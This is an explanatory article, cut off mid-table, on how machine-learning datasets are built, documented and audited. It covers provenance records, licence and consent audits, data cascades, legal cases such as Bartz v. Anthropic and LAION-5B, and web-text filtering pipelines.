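# Building, documenting and auditing machine-learning datasets: provenance, undocumented choices and hidden costs

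## What goes into a dataset and why its making is poorly recorded

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as sentences, photographs or patient records, that developers use to train or test a model. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Testing measures how well the model does on examples held back from training. What a model learns therefore depends on which examples people gathered, which ones they discarded, and how they labeled the rest.

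Data curation is the work of selecting, cleaning, labelling, describing and maintaining a dataset. It can leave two kinds of record. Provenance is the record of where each item came from, on what terms it was obtained, and what people have done to it since. Documentation is the written account, for people or machines, of how the dataset was made, what it contains and what it is fit for.

### The stages of making a dataset

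In electronics, every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. The sheet's headings follow the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

In an invented example, a broadband company wants a model that sorts customer messages into four queues for billing, faults, cancellations and everything else. Each message can go to only one queue, even if it disputes a bill and ends with a threat to leave. An analyst exports 41,200 messages sent through the company's web form from January to March, which leaves out customers who prefer to telephone.

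A script then filters out 6,300 messages that are not in English and 9,900 that have fewer than five words, which leaves 25,000. The analyst draws 5,000 of these at random. The length rule is meant to remove junk such as "hello" and "test", but it also removes many of the plainest cancellations, such as "cancel my contract".

Annotation is the adding of labels, ratings or demonstrations to data, by people or by models. Here two temporary workers each label all 5,000 messages and choose the same queue for 4,400 of them. Their annotator agreement, or how often they give the same label, is 88%, though researchers usually correct this figure for matches expected by chance. A supervisor settles the other 600 and, on the second day, rules that a complaint about price counts as billing even if the customer threatens to leave. Nobody rechecks the first day's labels. If the dataset has stated criteria,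 some of those labels are now label errors, meaning that they are wrong by those criteria.

The analyst then puts 4,000 messages in a training set and 1,000 in a test set. The web form offers a ready-made sentence for reporting a fault, so the export is full of near-duplicate messages. Many appear in both sets, so the test score partly measures how well the model has memorized the training messages. The analyst spends an afternoon writing half a page on the file format and the four labels, then uploading the dataset to a shared drive. In the autumn the company starts selling mobile contracts, and messages arrive about SIM cards, which have no queue. Maintaining the dataset would require new labels, but the analyst has changed jobs.

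The finished file contains 5,000 tidy rows. An audit is a systematic check of an existing dataset for errors, duplicates, personal data, licence problems or misleading cues. An audit of this file would find the near-duplicates, but the missing cancellations would be much harder to detect because the evidence is in the messages that the script deleted.

Small decisions of this sort matter in famous datasets too. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that shaped modern computer vision. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how a later team rebuilt it by following its documented procedure, with images from the same period, but got a dataset with different statistical properties. Most of the difference came from how the team combined several annotators' answers into one label. Changing the level of agreement required produced a vastly different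 dataset.

### The main kinds of training data

The customer messages are labelled examples, and a small model could learn from them alone. Developers usually train a large language model on several kinds of data in turn. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the amounts of nearly all of them for one openly documented model.

Pretraining comes first and uses text from web crawls, books and articles. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) or to fill in tokens that the developers have hidden, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. No one has to label the text, because the correct tokens are already in it. Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens at this stage, too many for anyone to read.

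Supervised fine-tuning uses labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the model should learn to give. Training makes that output more likely. Instella-MoE was fine-tuned on about 2.9 million of these examples. Either a person or a model can write the outputs, and those written by a model are called synthetic data. When developers train one model on another's outputs, the model that wrote them is called the teacher model.

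Preference ratings compare several answers to one prompt. In the classic method, people rank the answers, a reward model learns to predict their rankings as a score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Instella-MoE used 150,000 pairs. The word "preference" describes these pairs only loosely, because each contains a chain of reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the stronger model's is counted as better.

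Agent data is the newest kind. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, such as a code editor or a browser. It works in a software environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including all messages, actions and tool outputs. *State2State* (2026) describes two main ways to train on this data. The model can imitate expert trajectories, or it can attempt tasks itself and receive rewards from a verifier, a program or model that scores each attempt. A verifier can reject a correct attempt (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

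A dataset's size is informative only if the unit is given. Agent datasets look small when counted in rows, but a single row can be very long. *SETA* (2026) collected 1,488 trajectories from a teacher model working at a computer terminal and trained on the 1,112 that earned full reward. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 5,115 software-engineering records with 0.309 billion tokens in total, about 60,000 each, and 707,052 simpler tool-use records that average about 5,400 tokens.

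### Why the work goes unrecorded

Two studies show how little is recorded about datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Only 7.1% have a training dataset listed in the metadata field meant for it. That figure should be discounted somewhat because most of these models are obscure, and fewer than 8% have even one "like". But documentation is incomplete for popular datasets too. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 of them and found that makers most often explained how to use the data and very rarely explained how they had generated it or would maintain it.

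The documentation of major language models is little better. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, and the average score was 8.9. Developers often disclosed less about later releases than earlier ones. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, they newly met a criterion 28 times and stopped meeting one 38 times. Meta's first Llama report, for instance, listed named data sources with their proportions, but its successors had no equivalent. The scores measure only what developers publish, so an outsider can't tell whether a company never recorded the missing information or recorded it and kept it private.

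Dataset making is poorly recorded partly because data work earns little credit. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) took the title of their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, from a practitioner in Indian healthcare. The people they interviewed said that models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while care for data was hard to track and went unrewarded. University courses also taught on small, clean, ready-made datasets, so graduates had never had to define or document one.

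Reuse makes the record less complete, because a dataset's makers document, at best, what its first use requires. In research on data about learners, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counts 172 open datasets behind 204 papers, and 67.4% of the datasets came from an earlier publication. The chains of reuse are longer for language models. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents trace the sources of 83 popular datasets for the stages after pretraining, using project pages, papers and blogs. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One derived dataset, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 38% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, which its makers never deliberately included. The method can only find links that someone wrote down, so the full network is probably larger. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that makers of reinforcement-learning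 datasets have reused much earlier material without attribution.

The decisions are also spread over many people. Even the invented example needed an analyst, two annotators and a supervisor, and Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds database, legal and licensing teams to the people usually involved. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) report that, according to practitioners, each team could explain its own stage but no role was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it.

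### Data cascades

The best-known evidence of the consequences is an interview study by Sambasivan and colleagues. Between May and July 2020, they held interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 practitioners who applied AI where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, such as in cancer detection, landslide warning and the prevention of poaching. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States, and 14 in or on East and West Africa. The researchers defined a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

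They sorted the cascades by what had set them off:

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject area | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards for those involved | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

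The cases behind the table are often mundane. Developers trained models for eye disease on spotless images, and the models failed in clinics when specks of dust got onto the images. A traffic camera shifted slightly in the weather, and the system stopped detecting violations. Physical cascades like these could take two to three years to surface. A robotics team lost four months of medical data because metadata was missing and collaborators changed the format without understanding the context. By contrast, an ocean-research team rescued a large part of a rare dataset because somebody had written down the time of a lunch break.

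The percentages measure how many people reported a cascade, so they don't give a rate per project or dataset. The groups are small (the documentation row is based on 11 people, five of them in the African group), and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. The study is good evidence that cascades happen in many settings and of how they unfold, but it can't show how much more often they happen in one region than in another.

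Paullada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey of the computer vision and language processing literature from the same period. They described a habit of collecting whatever data was available, and they traced datasets that had spread beyond their makers' control. The US National Institutes of Health gathered diabetes records from the Gila River Indian Community, and these became a practice exercise that programmers have used thousands of times, mostly for work unrelated to diabetes. Duke University took down a dataset of campus surveillance footage in June 2019, but copies continued to circulate and appear in papers. Paullada and colleagues wanted datasets to be collected carefully and kept tied to their context, and accepted that these would be smaller and more expensive.

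Pretraining has since moved in the opposite direction, to datasets of trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, careful selection does help. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two sets of 512,000 examples from the same pool. It scored an average of 1.5 points higher across eleven benchmarks with the set chosen to address its observed errors than with a random set. That gain is in benchmark scores, though, which Paullada and colleagues thought the field relied on too much.

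Newer interviews mostly confirm the earlier findings on cascades. Between April and June 2026, Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, many of them in the car industry. Data defects still travelled downstream, even in mature engineering organisations where neglect was a less likely cause. These defects have become harder to trace. In a driving system that goes straight from camera image to steering, a fault in the data shows up in how the vehicle drives. Teams have also begun to check data with models. One engineer described training a model on labelled laser scans, running it over the whole collection and flagging unusually large errors as possible bad labels. This method can check far more data than human reviewers could, but the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it misses whatever those labels consistently get wrong.

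### Bad, unsuitable or unknown

People use "bad data" for three different situations, and each calls for a different response.

Some data is wrong for almost any purpose and has to be repaired or collected again. In one wildlife project from the 2020 interviews, field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, so it logged a position every hour instead of every five minutes.

Data can also be accurate but unsuitable for a particular use. The idea that quality means fitness for use goes back to management research of the 1990s. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that cars record their own crashes, but the most violent impacts destroy the recorder. The product owner estimated that a file of 10,000 crashes lacks the worst tenth, which accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. Every row may be correct, and the file may work well for studying minor collisions, but anyone who wants to predict deaths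 needs another source because cleaning can't add the missing crashes.

In the remaining case, the record is missing, so nobody can tell whether the data is good, bad or suitable. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two health datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned site where users share data. They found no information about when, where, why or how either dataset was collected. QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works, reported a score of 0 out of 9 on a standard set of provenance items. The files contain thousands of duplicated patients and suspiciously few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). Different papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization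 and the consultancy McKinsey.

The records may be invented, or they may be real but badly handled. Cleaning the data can't show which, and until that is known, the only safe course is not to use them in patient care. Researchers had nonetheless built prediction models on them in 125 published studies, and Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice. When challenged, one author pointed to 25 other articles that had used the same data. Journals had retracted seven of the papers by July 2026. The stroke table stayed online, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reported, and researchers were still training models on it.

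## Establishing where data came from and on what terms

The stroke and diabetes files on Kaggle have no provenance record, and nobody can reconstruct one from the numbers alone. Someone has to write the record while collecting the data and update it whenever the data changes.

### What a provenance record holds

Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, divide a provenance record into origins, transformations and revisions. Origins cover the source, the collector, the method and the date. Transformations cover every crop, clean-up and label, including who made it and when. Revisions cover additions, removals and versions. The list suits engineers who want to explain a model's behaviour, but it has no entry for a licence, consent or a content hash. A developer who may have to answer a rights holder also needs those.

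A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an item's exact contents. Identical files have the same hash, while a file that differs by one comma has a completely different one. With these additions, a record for a single item has seven fields:

| Field | What it holds | What its absence causes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Page address or file name, and the author | Nobody can find the original or its owner |
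| Date | When the author made the item and when someone collected it | Nobody can tell which terms applied |
| Licence | The terms on this item, with a link to their text | Users guess |
| Consent | What the person or website had agreed to at the time | Developers can't act on a later refusal |
| Transformations | Each filter, crop, translation or rewrite | Nobody can tell which step caused an error |
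| Content hash | The fingerprint of the item in its present form | Exact copies are hard to find |
| Version | The release of the dataset that contains the item | Two teams use different files under one name |

Licence and consent are easy to confuse. A photographer can license a street scene for any use even though the people in it never consented. Provenance records for agent trajectories need additional fields, such as the version of the software environment.

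Developers also have to decide where to keep the record. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that a separate file tends to go missing, so they write the record into the image file itself. They demonstrate this with a synthetic picture of two dogs in a park, storing the prompt, the random seed and the requirement the picture was meant to meet. They filled in the record by hand, and they expect difficulties with hundreds of thousands of images. An embedded record is also lost if any program that later opens and saves the image fails to copy it.

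### One item through three merges

Suppose a plumber posts an answer on a home-repair forum in March 2021 about how to bleed a radiator. The forum publishes its posts under CC BY-SA 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they name the author and release adaptations on the same terms. In June 2023 a graduate student collects this answer and 18,000 others, and fills in all seven fields for each.

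The student's supervisor then merges the collection with four more from other forums. The five files have different columns, so the script keeps only the text, page address, licence and hash, which all five share. It also strips out formatting codes and the plumber's sign-off. The old hash no longer matches the text, and nobody computes a new one.

Next, a team building an instruction dataset merges the supervisor's file with 60 others. Every file has to fit three columns: question, answer and source. For the supervisor's data, the source column holds only the name of the parent dataset, HomeForums. The team publishes its conversion code under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and whoever uploads the data enters that licence in the dataset's licence field.

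In the third merge, an engineer at a company combines the instruction dataset with three similar ones and has a model rewrite the answers in a friendlier tone. The engineer then removes near-duplicates and uploads 2.4 million rows under the MIT licence, which is also permissive.

| Field | As collected | First merge | Second merge | Third merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Page address and username | Page address | "HomeForums" | "community" |
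| Date | Posted March 2021, collected June 2023 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Licence | CC BY-SA 4.0 | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Apache 2.0, wrongly | MIT, wrongly |
| Consent | Site allowed crawling that day | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Transformations | None | Clean-up, unrecorded | Reformatting, unrecorded | Rewriting, unrecorded |
| Content hash | Correct | Out of date | Lost | Lost |
| Version | 1.0 | Lost | Lost | Lost |

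If the plumber asks the company to delete the answer, the engineer has no name to search for, and searching for the original sentences finds nothing because a model has rewritten them. The engineer could trace the answer back through the instruction dataset and the supervisor's file to the page address, but only if all of these are still online and someone remembers the order. Removing near-duplicates makes this even harder. If two parent datasets contained the same answer, the script kept one copy and deleted the other, along with its licence label.

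### What an audit of 1,858 datasets found

The wrong licence in the second merge is a common mistake. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the initiative's lawyers and machine-learning researchers audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which contain 1,858 separate datasets. They found that people who upload datasets often mistake a licence on code for a licence on data, and that people who repackage data frequently overwrite "share-alike" terms like those on the plumber's answer.

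For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to code and data), in the paper, and on the collection's page. The annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data specifically. If there were several, the strictest counted. The annotator classed the dataset as open to commercial use, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified. The researchers then compared the result with what each platform displayed.

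The headline results are that platforms omit the licence for about 70% of datasets and give the wrong category for over 50%. These figures overlap, because a blank counted as an error whenever the annotators found a licence somewhere else. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves the blanks out:

| Platform | Shows no licence | Disagrees with the audit, counting blanks | Disagrees where it shows a licence |
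|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 14% |

Missing labels were therefore the larger problem, but the labels on Hugging Face were also unreliable. The site marked 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues agreed that 176 of them were, found no data licence for 164, and found that the terms of the other 122 ruled out commercial use.

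Their own search left the licences of 30% of datasets unspecified. It also relied on what dataset makers had declared, and many makers own little of what they publish because they compiled it from other people's writing. A student who puts a permissive licence on 18,000 forum posts hasn't acquired any rights from the people who posted them. The researchers also treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3% of all the licences found, so this choice affects many datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that it is disputed whether the terms bind third parties.

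The audit describes data from 2023 and earlier, and the licensing habits it measured were already changing. In most earlier years, between half and four-fifths of new datasets had no licence, but only 12% of those released in 2023 lacked one. Non-commercial or academic-only terms also became more common, covering 61% of the datasets from 2023, compared with an average of 20% before.

Later research examined whether licence terms are kept when data and models are reused. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets and models into software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* checked for the licence text and copyright notice, which even permissive licences require anyone who passes the material on to include.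 Of 3,338 datasets, 96.5% lacked the licence text. Among models built on datasets with complete notices, only about 28% kept those notices. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 2023 percentages because the samples and tests differ. But more datasets now have a licence label, often without the documents that would make it valid.

### Websites that withdraw consent

A licence usually stays the same after publication, but a website can change its rules for crawlers at any time by editing robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. The file has no legal force of its own, although the major search engines respect it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used robots.txt to measure how far websites had restricted AI developers' access.

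"Consent in Crisis" examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three large public datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest contributors, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random. For every month from January 2016 to April 2024, the researchers retrieved each site's robots.txt and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred a crawler run by at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the non-profit Common Crawl.

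In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets was restricted. By April 2024 the share had risen to between 5% and 7%, and among the largest contributors it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase was largest for news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published the names of their AI crawlers, which allowed site owners to block them by name.

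The measure overstates the restrictions any one developer faced, since a site that barred only OpenAI still counted. Among the largest sources in C4, restrictions applied to OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of the text, to Anthropic's for 13.3%, to Google's AI crawler for 9.8% and to Meta's for 4.1%. Some of these gaps may reflect how well known each company's crawler was, since site owners who list AI crawlers one by one will miss any they haven't heard of. Many sites also had terms of service that contradicted their robots.txt files. The terms restricted the use of 45% to 55% of the text, far more than robots.txt did, but most crawlers can't read terms of service.

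These changes are why a record needs a date. The crawl behind C4 took place in April 2019, when almost no site had rules about AI. A developer who trains on C4 today can point out that the sites allowed crawling then, and a newspaper can reply that it forbids crawling now. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether silence in 2019 amounted to consent. If the record includes the crawl date and the rules at the time, both sides can at least argue about the same facts.

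Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2% to 4% of the text would be restricted by April 2025. Data from Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities released in September 2025, provide a rough check. Its developers applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to both old and new crawls, and removed about 8% of their English text. The result is close to the forecast, although the datasets and the lists of crawlers differ.

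### Tracking whole collections or single records

To act on a withdrawal, a developer has to find the material. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that tracks data by collection. It generates a "data provenance card" that lists the creators, sources, licence and links to the originals for each dataset in a mixture. A company can use the card to leave out every non-commercial dataset before training. It doesn't help a developer find the plumber's material, because it shows that HomeForums is in the mixture but has no information about individual rows.

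Record-level tracking attaches source and licence information to each row. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a system that does this with linked tables. One lists authors, and another lists sections (source files or parts of them) with each section's authors, licence and year. A third has an entry for each row of the finished dataset, with the row's content hash and the sections it came from. The developer registers the authors and sections, then adds one line of code where the pipeline writes a row to disk.

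When an author withdraws, the developer marks that author as revoked, which changes a single entry. The next query finds the author's sections and every row that came from them. The developer can delete those rows in a separate step, or undo the revocation. Because training pipelines convert text into tokens and pack them into large binary files, Xue added an index of how many tokens each document produced. The order and lengths of the documents are enough to work out which part of the packed file belongs to which author.

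Xue tested the system on Chinese Wikipedia, which has a public list of everyone who edited each page. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor was linked to 99. A developer who knew only that the contributor was somewhere in the dataset would have to discard all 10,000 records, 101 times as many as necessary. For the most prolific contributor, linked to 7,953 records, the factor was 1.3. Record-level tracking is therefore most useful for people who contributed little of the dataset.

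That prolific contributor is InternetArchiveBot, a program that edits pages automatically. The test counted every editor of a page as an author of the whole page, so a request in the bot's name would remove four-fifths of the sample. Every record in the test had several authors, so deleting one person's material also deleted other people's. The system can only be as precise as the attribution it receives. Xue could separate contributors more finely in the Linux kernel's source code, where version control names the author of each line. Removing Linus Torvalds's work from 1,000 files by deleting the whole files would have deleted nine times as many lines as necessary.

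How much tracking slows processing depends mostly on the software used with it. With Hugging Face's data tools, tracking slowed the processing of Wikipedia text by 1.3% to 4.0%. With Datatrove, a faster pipeline, the slowdown was 2.1% to 19.0%, and it reached 41.2% on kernel code, whose small files take little time to process even without tracking. The records increased storage by 23% to 33% for Wikipedia and 1% to 6% for the kernel. Looking up an author among 220,000 rows took about 80 milliseconds.

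A developer can't add OriginBlame's authorship records to a dataset that already exists. The system passes on authorship that the source already states, such as in an edit history or a code repository's log, and by design it doesn't infer authorship. Once someone has merged the files and dropped the username column, the developer would have to go back to the original sources and run the whole pipeline again. The system recovered 96% to 98% of its links after Xue altered a tracked dataset, but it did so by comparing the new rows with the old records. It also tracks only one step, from the raw source to the finished file, so a company that starts from someone else's merged collection can trace a row no further back than that collection's columns allow.

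Tracking where records came from is far more useful before training than after it, because finding a contributor's records does not remove their effect on a model that has already trained on them. Machine unlearning methods adjust a trained model to weaken the effect of chosen examples. Xue tested two of them on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using the records of three contributors. Under one method, unlearning a contributor's records did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge than unlearning the same number of random records. But given the start of an answer it was supposed to have forgotten, the model could still complete it in 50% to 88% of cases, compared with 76% before any unlearning. For random records, the figure after unlearning was 5% to 45%. The other method hardly made the model forget anything, and all these results come from single runs.

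### Pirated books: Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest known payment over the origin of training data is the $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled the following summer that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic could lawfully hold scans of paper books it had bought. The same text could therefore be lawful or unlawful to hold depending on where the copy came from, which a dataset's source field should record.

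Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Most of the pirated books didn't qualify. According to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book needed a standard identifier such as an ISBN, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it. The final list has 482,460 works, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic settlement update*.

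The court granted final approval on 20 July 2026. Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that lawyers for the authors had planned to pay about $2,200 per title in the first half of November. In late November the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, which cover about 70% of each award. The rest will follow once Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. That payment is $450 million plus interest, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026).

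Anthropic knew where it had obtained the books, so better records would not have prevented the case. But the settlement shows how much using material from the wrong source can cost, and the payments have shown how hard it is to establish who owns the works. Owners have claimed about 91% of the listed works. For some of these, authors and publishers disagree about how to split the money, and the administrator is holding payment until they agree or a court-appointed official decides. Ownership is likely to be harder to establish for an ordinary web page than for these published books, which have identifiers and registered copyrights.

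### Illegal images: LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a different kind of failure, because its makers didn't know what it contained. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. No person had looked at more than a tiny fraction of the images, but developers used parts of the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

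In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION's dataset included links to images of child abuse. They had compared the images with hashes of known illegal material and identified 3,226 suspected entries, about 1,000 of which outside organisations confirmed. LAION took the dataset offline. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* presents the discovery as one of several events that month that warn about poorly understood data.

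In August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version that removed 2,236 links matching lists held by child-protection organisations. Anyone with an old copy or a dataset derived from it could then delete the entries that were missing from the new release. They could do this because each entry still had its web address, the field that the plumber's answer lost in the second merge. The new release didn't change models already trained on the images, and old copies would be cleaned only if their owners heard about the problem and acted on it.

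### Why copies outlive a withdrawal

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) explains why many people who own copies of a dataset never act when it is withdrawn. The study covers nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of images of people. Researchers kept using two of these after their makers withdrew them in 2019: DukeMTMC, the Duke University footage, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people.

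The datasets remained available partly because removing the official download did not remove copies on other people's servers and file-sharing networks. Derived datasets are harder to deal with. Other groups had cropped images of pedestrians from the Duke footage to make DukeMTMC-ReID, a benchmark for recognizing the same person on different cameras, and had cleaned up MS-Celeb-1M for training face-recognition systems. These versions had their own names, download pages and citations, so a researcher could use one without ever visiting the original page that had been taken down.

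Peng and colleagues also thought the withdrawals were unclear. If a download page vanishes without explanation, a user can't tell whether the makers object to further use or have just stopped hosting the data. They recommended that makers give the reason, say what they expect of people who already have the data, and set terms for derived datasets from the start. They also wanted makers to keep looking after a dataset after release, because many of the harms appeared only as others adapted it.

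A withdrawal notice has to be passed along the same chain of datasets as the data, and any merge that drops the source field breaks that chain. Hashes would identify exact copies but miss cropped, cleaned or rewritten ones, which can be found only if they carry a record of the data they were made from.

### Is full tracking possible at web scale?

Many developers think it is impossible to track rights completely. In written evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee that leading models could not be trained without copyrighted material. Copyright covers almost everything people write, from blog posts to forum messages, and applies without registration. C4 draws on 15.9 million web domains and Dolma on 45.2 million. Most pages name no licence, many name no author, and a page may quote or copy text from elsewhere. Nobody is going to trace the owner of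 every paragraph on the web when even dividing the money for some registered books takes a court-appointed official.

Complying strictly with every licence can also make a dataset worse, because the developer has to leave out much of the most varied material. Mahari and colleagues found that fine-tuning datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task, compared with 1.7 for those open to commercial use. Part of that variety came from model-generated datasets, which made up 45.5% of the restricted group and 12.8% of the commercial one.

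This argument is persuasive about permission but much weaker about record-keeping. A crawler has the address, the date and the robots.txt rules when it fetches a page, and computing a hash takes almost no time. Dataset builders can keep these fields without knowing who owns the text, and can use them later if an owner appears or a site changes its rules. In Xue's measurements, much finer tracking slowed processing by a few per cent in some pipelines and far more in others. Those tests stopped at 712 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data for Instella-MoE, so the slowdown at full scale is still unknown.

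Respecting websites' opt-outs seems to harm model performance less than developers feared. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. General knowledge was almost unaffected, but excluding major publishers made the models worse in specialized areas such as biomedicine. The loss could grow as more sites opt out, and the findings may not hold for larger models.

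Some researchers have built corpora only from text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, code, government documents, old books and Wikipedia. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on ordinary web text with similar computing budgets. The Common Pile models did well on code and academic knowledge but less well on everyday common sense, probably because few people put open licences on writing about sport or hobbies. Common Corpus, a separate project, has gathered about 2 trillion tokens in many languages on similar principles.

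These projects show that a model can be capable by the standard of 2023 without training on unlicensed text. They don't show that anyone could build a leading model of 2026 this way. Instella-MoE, which is far from the largest, used 7.1 trillion tokens for pretraining, several times what either corpus contains.

Openly licensed corpora also depend on the licence labels that Mahari and colleagues found unreliable. Anyone can upload another person's work under an open licence (known as licence laundering), and an automatic filter will accept it. Kandpal and colleagues therefore chose sources whose licences they had reason to trust, and picked video channels by hand. This is feasible for 30 sources but would not be for 45 million domains. A developer who needs trillions of tokens can still record where each page came from and remove it on request, but will be relying on the law rather than permission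 to use most pages.

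## Filtering and mixing data, and the choices that go unrecorded

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. The Allen Institute for AI began with 252.6 billion web documents when it built Dolma 3, the corpus used to train its open language model Olmo 3. Text from 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80, ended up in the training mix. The institute's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the amount removed at most steps, so Dolma 3 is the main example here of a filtering pipeline, the series of programs that turns raw pages into training text.

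### Extracting and screening the text

A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, adverts and styling. An extractor is a program that selects which parts to keep as text. When developers choose an extractor, they also accept its thresholds, such as how many links a block of text may contain. A poor choice removes writing by people who use tables, lists or code.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors on the same pages and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so under more than one extractor. Models trained on the three versions scored similarly on general language benchmarks. The researchers then added pages with data tables to the training data and tested 7-billion-parameter models on questions about tables. The scores were 11.9 with resiliparse (which the Olmo team also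 used), 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which usually deletes tables.

Next, a classifier estimates the probability that each page is in the wanted language, and the developer discards pages that score below a chosen minimum. Dolma 3 required 0.65 for English. The older C4 required 0.99, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The two corpora used different classifiers, so these minimums don't show how much stricter C4 was. A minimum that is too high removes text that mixes languages or uses a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data. When the wanted language isn't English, this step can remove nearly everything. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, reports that the language filter cut one crawl from 2.3 billion documents to 19.2 million.

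Hand-written rules do much of the remaining work. The Olmo team ran its filters in this order:

| Filter | Documents removed | Share of the starting pool |
|---|---|---|
| Banned words in the web address | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
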